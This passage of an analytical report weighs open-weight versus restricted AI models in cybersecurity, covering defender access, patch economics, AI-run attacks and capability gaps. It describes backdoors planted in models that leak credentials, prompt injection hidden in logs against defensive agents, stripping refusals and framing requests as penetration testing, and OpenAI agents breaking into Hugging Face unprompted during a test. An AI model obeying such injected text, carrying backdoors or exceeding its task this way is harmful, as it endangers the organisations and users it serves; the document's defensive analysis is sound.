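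Saxe argues that attackers took a risk when they used a hosted model. They could open fake accounts and trick the model into helping, but the provider kept logs that might later reveal their methods and targets. He thinks this discouraged many of them from using AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed the risk, because attackers could run a capable agent privately and easily retrain it to accept any request. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they already sell stolen passwords. Meanwhile, defenders had lost access to Mythos, which runs on private servers where staff watch for misuse around the clock.

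Saxe concludes that policy should help defenders adopt AI quickly, even if some attackers also get access to the closed models. He wants the best models to go to companies' own security teams and to the firms that make security products, since most organisations will depend on those products.

Others drew similar conclusions from the Hugging Face case. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders. Forlini reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

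Sacks's argument doesn't hold because even Kimi K3 was well behind the most capable American models in the tests by CAISI and AISI. Removing the limits on those models would therefore give attackers something they could not already download. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told CNA that developers should redesign access to give different users different capabilities, instead of abandoning safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved in that direction with their access tiers.

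Saxe's argument doesn't support publishing the strongest weights. If logging discouraged attackers, as he argues, publication would remove that safeguard. He asks for much wider access to closed models, which providers could supply through vetting. But his evidence that logging deterred attackers is thin. He infers it from how little they seemed to use AI agents, and they may have had other reasons not to use them, such as already having methods that worked.

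His central point is persuasive: a restriction does little good if defenders wait for approval while attackers use something nearly as capable. But that doesn't justify the claim in his title that GLM-5.2 is a bigger emergency than Mythos, because an attacker with Mythos could probably do things that one with GLM-5.2 could not. The original restriction was meant to prevent those attacks.

### The work of running one's own copy

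A team that downloads a model takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. Microsoft and NVIDIA set out this work in a joint paper in October 2026, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The paper covers 30 types of risk in five groups, including cybersecurity and data protection. The companies argue that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and they don't consider open weights inherently riskier. But they say a downloaded model often comes without those safeguards.

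Defenders who use open weights risk getting a copy that somebody has altered. Retraining a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without making it noticeably worse at its tasks. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise organisations to check where a file came from before testing how it behaves. If the developer has signed the file cryptographically, the recipient can confirm that it is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the two companies recommend recording its integrity as an unresolved risk.

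Testing is a weak substitute because a backdoor can stay inactive until a particular input triggers it. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in a small Qwen model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When a programming agent running on the altered model encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. Some model files can also run hidden code as soon as someone loads them.

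A tampered model would be especially dangerous for a team in Hugging Face's position, since the logs the model analyses may contain working passwords. Running it on machines with no route to the internet would prevent most leaks of those passwords, but would not stop a backdoored model from leaving something out of its report.

A signature can't rule out a backdoor that the original developer put in the model. F5 Labs, a security research group, points out that the makers of open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data, so users can't know everything the models were trained on. Users of closed models have the same problem and can't examine the weights either, but their provider monitors the service and can be held to a contract.

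Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that an organisation can update faster than the model itself, such as filters, limits on use and human review. A large security team can manage these controls, but a volunteer with one rented server probably can't, so the volunteer may benefit from the controls that a provider runs as part of vetted access.

### Small maintainers and countries without a leading developer

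Much of the software that companies depend on comes from projects with few staff. Their maintainers can apply as individuals for defensive access, but not for the offensive tiers. Anthropic's first programme reached only a tiny share of those the company expected to need such a model. Delangue argued on X that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models.

Vetted access can protect people outside the programme. Everyone who installed Firefox 150 benefited from Mozilla's access to Mythos. It is therefore reasonable to start with widely used software when places are limited, but this doesn't help a hospital that relies on an obscure scheduling program that no selected partner has reason to examine.

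This harms security as well as fairness. Commey argues that additional maintainers bring knowledge of different code, languages and legal settings, which more copies of the same defensive procedure would not add. A provider could help by scanning small projects on request and sending the results privately to their maintainers, who would not need direct access to the model.

Defenders don't have to apply for access to a model with open weights, but they still have to pay for the hardware to run it. In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough to analyse such an attack, since smaller organisations don't have a server full of expensive chips. The success with the much larger GLM-5.2 does not show whether a model of that size would be good enough.

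Another government can also cut off access for countries that have no leading developer. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Forlini. Anthropic released the models again on 30 June, after the government lifted the controls. A vetted foreign defender could have lost access to Mythos because of a reported bypass of Fable, a different version of the model, by someone else.

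An export order cannremove weights that people have already downloaded, but a government can block the next release, and a developer can choose not to release the weights. The Chinese developer Alibaba, for example, has withheld those of Qwen4-Max. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and CNA reports that Beijing has used open models to present itself as an alternative to the United States. Beijing may stop supporting open models if they no longer serve that purpose. Countries that depend on these models are therefore exposed to decisions in Beijing as well as in Washington.

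A government could keep a tested open-weight model on public servers for its hospitals and utilities, similar to Bianco's shared model for industries, while negotiating vetted access to stronger models. If the negotiations failed, the hospitals and utilities could still use the open-weight model.

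## Why new offensive capability may help attackers first

Access to a good model, hosted or downloaded, protects people only once someone has used it to fix something. An attacker needs one flaw and one working exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, confirm it, write and test a fix, and get it installed on every machine that runs the program. If models speed up the attacker's steps more than the defenders', a new capability can help attackers first, even if both sides get it on the same day.

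### Two chains of steps

In a hypothetical example, a model needs one day to find a flaw in a mail server and another to write an exploit, so an attacker can strike on day 2. The developers, using the same model, also find the flaw after one day. They spend three days confirming it and four writing and testing a fix, which they release on day 8. Half of the servers have the fix by day 20, 18 days after the first possible attack. If a better model finds the flaw in an hour and writes the exploit in another, the attack can come after two hours, and the fix reaches half of the servers on day 19. Both sides are faster, but the dangerous period has grown from 18 days to about 19.

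The example assumes that the defenders' other steps take as long as before. Models have started to speed up some of those steps too, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) explains in its study of what it costs to find and repair flaws.

| Step | Who must do it | What models speed up | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both sides | Reading unfamiliar code and suggesting possible flaws | Little, apart from choosing where to look |
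| Write an exploit | The attacker, and sometimes the defender as proof | Drafting and trying out attack code | Making it reliable against a well-protected target |
| Confirm the flaw | The defender | Test cases that reproduce the problem | Deciding whether it is real and how serious it is |
| Write and test a fix | The defender | Draft patches and tests | Checking for side effects and preparing a release |
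| Install the fix | Every user | Little so far | Scheduling restarts, and finding machines nobody looks after |

The attacker can skip the last three rows of the table. The defender's work also has to be more reliable. An exploit that works on one target in a hundred may be good enough for a criminal, but a patch is unacceptable if it breaks the program for one customer in a hundred.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

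Attackers already move quickly once a flaw is public. From January to June 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) observed attacks on flaws that had a published proof of concept, a working demonstration of the exploit. Of these attacks, 88 percent came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

In one case, a researcher published a proof of concept for a Linux flaw on 29 April, the day the flaw became public. CrowdStrike saw people running the code widely the next day. About 94 percent of the events in the first 24 hours looked like tests of the published code, but a hacking group linked to Belarus was active just over 20 hours after the disclosure.

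The 88 percent figure describes attacks, but most flaws are never attacked. Each publicly listed flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. Pesoli and colleagues cite the company VulnCheck, which by the end of 2025 had confirmed attacks on only about 1 percent of the flaws numbered that year. Defenders would have a much easier job if they knew which 1 percent to repair first.

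Defenders sometimes have no time to patch a flaw before attackers use it. VulnCheck found 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and attackers had used about 256 of them (28.96 percent) on or before the day of CVE publication. To prevent those first attacks, defenders would have had to find the flaws sooner, because even faster patching after publication would have come too late.

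CrowdStrike points out that the rush to exploit new flaws is older than today's leading models, so the speed alone does not show that AI caused it. Models could still make it worse by letting attackers act without waiting for someone to publish a demonstration. A patch shows which code the vendor changed, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the change to the flaw. *Malware Activity*, a round-up by the consultancy Ankura, describes attackers doing this with a patch for Microsoft's SharePoint. More than 10,000 SharePoint servers were visible on the internet, though many may already have had the patch.

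Defenders' speed is harder to put into one number. Pesoli and colleagues list time to patch among the figures to watch but give no value for it. An average would also hide how widely installation times vary after a vendor releases a fix. A browser can update itself overnight, while a factory may wait for its next planned shutdown before patching a controller.

### cURL's two floods of reports

cURL is a networking tool that billions of devices use. For years its maintainers paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and about 15 percent of the reports described real ones. Happe and colleagues recount that in 2025 this share fell to 5 percent while the number of reports reached a record. Most of the bad reports were obvious inventions by language models. The maintainers had needed to read about seven reports to find one real flaw, and now they had to read 20.

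The project tried submission forms, detection of AI-written text and checks on the sender's reputation, none of which worked well. In early 2026 it stopped paying rewards, but this did not reduce the number of reports.

By the time the reports got better, the maintainers had started using language models themselves. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's founder, described "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". Good reports are preferable, but they can take more time than bad ones because maintainers have to write, test and release a fix instead of just rejecting the report.

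Something similar seems to have happened across the software industry. Happe and colleagues report that March and April 2026 had the highest numbers of new CVE entries since the system began in 1999. The Linux kernel maintainers attributed the rise in their own entries to better reports and acknowledged that language models had played a part.

A record number of published flaws is ambiguous evidence of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. When defenders find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safer, but attackers can use the published details to target everyone who hasn't. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* quotes CrowdStrike's researchers, who think leading models are probably adding to the volume of published flaws while defenders have less and less time to patch.

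Overworked maintainers are also easier to deceive. An attacker can submit a patch that fixes one flaw and quietly adds another. Happe and colleagues cite research in which this attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and in which automated defences caught only around 62 percent of the malicious patches.

### What a fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap discovery moves the bottleneck from finding flaws to dealing with them. In slightly simplified notation, their model of the cost is:

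cost per accepted flaw = (G + V + R + T) / (N × p)

G is the cost of generating reports, V is the cost of checking them, R is the cost of preparing fixes and tests, and T is the cost of the maintainers' review and release. N is the number of reports, and p is the share that describe real security flaws. Better models greatly reduce G. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos that produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 or more, each finding cost at most $833 to generate, excluding V, R and T.

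An earlier project with Firefox gives a value for p. Over two weeks, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so it had about five reports to assess for each accepted flaw. Suppose the model runs cost $10,000 and an expert paid $150 an hour spent an hour on each report. Checking the reports would cost $16,800, and the total for G and V would be about $1,220 per accepted flaw. If the model runs cost a tenth as much, the total would fall only to about $810.

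These inputs are invented but lie within the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues use for illustration. They leave out R and T, which the public accounts of the project do not quantify. The main problem for a volunteer is also time rather than money. Someone with ten free hours a week would need 11 weeks to check 112 reports, not counting repairs.

Organisations can increase their capacity to fix flaws by investing in it. Mozilla averaged 21.5 security fixes a month in 2025 and made 423 in April 2026, partly because it connected Mythos to its existing systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and testing patches. Few open-source projects have such systems. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want the companies that depend on open-source software to pay for checking flaws and drafting fixes before they send a report. They would judge the result by accepted fixes per hour of the maintainers'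 time. This seems a much better measure than the number of flaws a model finds, which can rise without making anyone safer.

### Attacks on record

CrowdStrike's October 2026 report has the best evidence of an attack run largely by models, because investigators recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a China-linked spy group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a scaffold in which a main agent assigns work to planner and worker agents. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points.

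The number of victims is less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes break-ins the company inferred with only moderate confidence.

The agents mostly used familiar techniques at unusual speed. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In the attack on one Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a stolen file from 2022 containing login keys. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since, so the operator did not need a model to find a flaw there.

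ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its weights, and on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of DeepSeek or paid for a hosted version. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), ARTEX users favour DeepSeek's Flash models because they are capable, fairly cheap, and have no noticeable safeguards when the user calls the work penetration testing. A hosted service with weak safeguards could offer the same three advantages.

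The price per token matters because agents process so much text. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the price Pesoli and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost $7,000 before discounts, which is affordable for a spy agency but a lot for a petty criminal.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used Claude, a closed model. Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that they were a security firm doing defensive tests, and it carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own. Anthropic hosts the model and could see the attackers' requests, so the evidence is good, though outsiders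 cannot check that percentage against the logs.

CrowdStrike studied four other groups that were active between May and August 2026 and had left their attack tools on publicly visible servers. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that the least skilled group had only a basic knowledge of security but still broke into a government domain and private organisations. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which normally runs on closed models, and gave it 819 sets of instructions from public repositories. Another group broke into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina, using one agent to plan and a second to carry out the steps. The article does not name the model that group used.

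Much less information is available about two cases from July 2026. Happe and colleagues mention the JadePuffer ransomware operation and an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in a single sentence and name no model for either, so neither can count as evidence about open or closed weights. The Thai attack used an open-source harness, but a harness is the program around the model and can be open source even when the model's weights are closed. ARTEX is open source too, and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

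Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer as the work of a language model alone. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group, quoted by iTnews, sees no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. They may define human involvement differently, since a model could carry out every technical step after a person has picked the victim and decided what to demand. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, but that was an accident during a test.

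Kaspersky, another security company, described a smaller campaign in which people still limited the speed of the attack. Help Net Security reports that the attackers broke into educational institutions by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it secured its foothold and examined the machine within two minutes. It later moved through the network, copied passwords and exported a database in under an hour. The complete takeover still took three to four days from installation.

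Counting these cases would be a poor way to compare open and closed models. A provider can discover misuse of its own service and publish a report, but misuse of a private copy is usually discovered only if investigators recover the attackers' files, so it is probably underreported. Attackers can also use closed models at somebody else's expense. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found a group stealing keys to AI services and using the stolen keys to pay for its search for more.

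Attackers used Claude despite its closed weights, but these allowed Anthropic to disrupt the 2025 campaign. CyberScoop reported that Vapor Panda's campaign, by contrast, was still active when CrowdStrike described it.

### The case that attackers keep the advantage

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect most organisations. Attackers either spent months on a valuable target or used crude automated tools on thousands of ordinary ones. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each of those thousands of ordinary targets, and it does not need to be an expert because failed attempts cost little.

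Suppose an attack on a small clinic succeeds 2 percent of the time and brings in a $20,000 ransom when it does, so each attempt earns $400 on average. If an attempt takes $1,000 of a hacker's time, the clinic is not worth attacking. If an agent can do it for $50, an attacker who tries 1,000 clinics can expect a profit of $350,000. Small organisations that were unprofitable to attack become worth attacking, even though the agent is no better at hacking than the person was.

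Zhang cites 2025 expert polling by Potter and colleagues, which suggests a growing consensus that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The poll records experts' expectations from before Mythos and ARTEX, so it provides little evidence about what has happened since. Zhang also repeats the common argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must guard against everything.

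The argument that new offensive capability helps attackers first is strongest for the initial break-in. Afterwards the attacker has to explore the network, steal credentials and move between machines, and a defender who notices any of these steps may be able to stop the rest. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that models have improved less at evading detection than at exploiting flaws. An agent sending 1,500 commands an hour should also be easy to notice, although it may stand out less as ordinary businesses run more agents of their own. CrowdStrike already finds it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI activity.

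Defensive agents also bring a new weakness. Happe and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate them through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material they read. For example, an intruder could leave text in a log telling the agent to ignore certain events.

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train agents to hack inside audited cyber ranges, then use what they learn to build agents that can only defend. Training the hacking agents is reasonable, since a defender needs to know what an attacker's agent would try. But it is difficult to build a capable agent that can't also attack. Moonshot had this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its ability to write exploits after the company removed the security data.

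### The case that defenders gain in the end

Developers can search their code for flaws before anyone else has it. If the developers of the hypothetical mail server had run the model on their code before releasing the server, they could have fixed the flaw before any attacker saw it. Users would not have had to install a patch, which is the slowest step in defending against an attack.

Pesoli and colleagues list other advantages that maintainers have over outside attackers. Maintainers have the full build system, the tests, knowledge of how people use the program and the authority to change it. They can also remove whole classes of flaw. Firefox's engineers read records of a model's failed attacks and saw that it had repeatedly tried to escape the browser's protections through a route that an earlier design change had closed. Such a change works against any attacker who depends on that route,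 whichever model they use.

Old software limits how soon testing before release helps defenders. Such testing does not protect a router whose manufacturer no longer updates it, and a stronger model may find flaws that an earlier one missed. Developers also have to keep up with flaws in the new code they write.

Better code would still leave attackers many other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22 percent with abused credentials and 16 percent with phishing. The security firm Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, put exploitation at 33 percent. If exploits become harder to find, some attackers will switch to stolen passwords. These figures also weaken the most alarming predictions about attackers, who gain less from easier access to new exploits when they already have other easy ways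 in.

A temporary advantage for attackers is therefore more plausible than a permanent one. Fixes take time to install, and models have so far done little to shorten that delay, but developers can avoid it for new code by testing before release. The advantage could still last many years against organisations with old equipment, and much less time against people whose browsers update automatically. A head start, which the economic model discussed later treats formally, helps defenders only if they use it to finish the slow steps, such as installing fixes.

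### Signs of a change

In VulnCheck's data for 2025, attackers used almost 29 percent of exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published. A sustained fall in this share would suggest that defenders were finding more of the dangerous flaws first, unless investigators had become worse at noticing early attacks.

A second indicator is the time from the first attack on a flaw until, say, 90 percent of affected machines have the fix. It would have to cover hospitals and small firms as well as browsers. Pesoli and colleagues would add the share of submitted reports that are correct and the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. If reports keep increasing while fixes per hour stay flat, defenders are accumulating known flaws that they cannot repair in time.

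Exploit prices might also help show whether models are making exploits easier to produce. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone through unknown flaws, according to a press report cited by Pesoli and colleagues. Industry sources in that report attributed rising prices to better-protected products. A sharp fall in prices might mean that models are making such exploits easier to produce, though buyers could also have found cheaper ways to get in.

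The share of attacks that succeed would be a better measure of whether defences are working than the number of attacks. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026, and had already seen 126 in October when it spoke to CyberScoop. The increase may be real, but the counts also depend on how many customers CrowdStrike watches and how well it recognises agents.

Perhaps the most direct test would be to run each new model on code that earlier models have searched and developers have since repaired. If the next model found only a handful of serious flaws in Firefox, the supply of flaws would seem to be running down, and defenders could expect their work to last. If it found another 271, each major model release would start a new race between attackers and defenders.

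## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos but not when another developer would offer a model as good. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on several cyber tests. The restriction still had some value because GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, which made it a poor substitute for attackers. Early access to a restricted model benefits defenders until roughly the release of equally capable open weights.

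### How far open-weight models trail

In its July 2026 study, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. It looked for earlier closed models that had performed about equally well and counted the months between the release dates. Each model had five attempts at each of AISI's 70 short tasks, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

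| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on the short tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under seven months older | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | About $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty. The result was the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. On the test network, GLM-5.2 progressed at a similar rate to Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such test networks.

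AISI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range mostly reflects different results on two kinds of test of the leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, rather than a margin of error. The model was further behind on the network test, where it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking.

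AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, and the testers tried again.

The study measured the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with. Defenders need to know how long the best closed model will remain unmatched, and that can be quite different from the measured age when progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI said its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

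Other estimates differ by a few months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall. By contrast, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap in hacking, measured on Epoch's cyber index. The choice of tests seems to affect the estimates by about as much as the change that AISI measured between 2025 and 2026.

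### What an attacker still needs

Published weights are useless to an attacker who can't run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that only 104 billion are active at a time. The model uses only a few of its many parts for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. However, all the parts normally have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

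An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten chips would barely hold Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights and leave almost no room for the text the model is processing, so an attacker would probably rent two eight-chip servers. At $3 per chip-hour, the servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A spy agency can easily afford this, but a petty criminal probably can't and would look for a careless hosting company that charges by the token.

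Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, so a specialist company can get the necessary hardware. GLM-5.3 is easier to run because it is at most a quarter of Kimi K3's size. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion.

Running costs can also favour open-weight models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the lower price only helps an attacker if some of those runs succeed. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, which may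 not match what an attacker pays elsewhere.

Attackers may also have to remove the model's refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and $4,400 worth of tokens, according to ilsoftware.it's *Anthropic*. They estimated that an experienced group would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,800 at $3 per GPU-hour. Many attackers could skip this step, because the unaltered model complied with 64 percent of requests presented as authorised security testing.

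Better software can offset a weaker model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests in which the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth of 18 models, with a score of 13. When the firm added a harness built for attacks, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points higher. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with an optimised harness, but it thought fully capable combinations of the two probably already existed. An attacker with such software may therefore not have to wait for an open-weight model that matches the best closed model on its own.

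Skill matters too, though perhaps less than it did. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from security researchers, and a beginner might have chosen the wrong flaws or failed to notice when the model went wrong.

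The time between two release dates is a poor estimate of when attacks will begin. A well-funded group with its own harness could start attacking within days of the model's publication. Others may wait until somebody offers a cheap service built on the model.

### Did an open equivalent of Mythos arrive?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the 4-to-7-month gap had continued, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November.

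Kimi K3 came earlier, in July, and was not yet equivalent to Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few runs, that difference could be luck, but Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22.

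Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far a model gets, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, but Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking skill depends on this benchmark alone.

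Irregular found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge on CyScenarioBench, the company's test of multistage operations, but it solved none on FrontierCyber, which requires finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved challenges on it in early 2026. The first open-weight success therefore came only months after the first closed-model success, though solving a first challenge is much easier than matching the best closed models.

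GLM-5.3 is a better candidate for the open equivalent of Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, evaluated it with vetted security partners for two weeks, and then published the weights, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

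Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It combined them into an attack that let a malicious page read any file on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in making an open-weight competitor look dangerous, but also in not admitting that the competitor nearly equals Mythos Preview. Government testers also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

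CAISI based that estimate on four benchmarks. On three of them, GLM-5.3 solved 40.4 percent of the tasks (SEC-Bench Pro), 9.4 percent (ExploitGym) and 7.7 percent (OSS-Fuzz). CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. Solving a hard task therefore raises a model's rating more than solving an easy one. On the scale in CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment, a 400-point increase in rating multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance.

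A four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with models from mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months would put it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos Preview by the first estimate but not by Epoch's, and neither estimate measures how well it can carry out a whole attack.

Irregular's tests suggest a larger gap for long attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. This suggests that GLM-5.3 was far behind the best closed models of September, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because Astra is much newer than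 Mythos Preview.

Some of GLM-5.3's skill may come from memorized code. In Irregular's tests of finding flaws in open-source code, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Memorized code is useful against popular open-source programs but not against a company's private software. ExploitBench uses public flaws, so memory could have raised the scores of both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

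DeepSeek's models also did well in later tests by the company Vals AI, which had models follow multistage instructions to attack simulated company networks. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports an average score of 73 percent for DeepSeek, against 81 percent for OpenAI's most advanced Daybreak model. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The scores should be read with caution, because very different models score almost the same on a Vals AI leaderboard. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra tie at 72.08 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 70.42 percent. The test may be too easy to separate them, or filters may be lowering some of their scores.

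An open-weight model therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by the end of August, near the early end of the forecast range. The evidence that one had matched it at carrying out complete network attacks is much weaker. One correct forecast, with a range three months wide, is little reason to expect the next jump in capability to reach open-weight models on the same schedule.

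### Does this make the dispute over Mythos moot?

Uren (2026) made the strongest version of the case against restriction in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which appeared in Lawfare two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. He argued that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to spend less effort on export bans and mandatory safeguards, and more on securing their own and private companies' systems. He wrote that they should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on their desktop computer.

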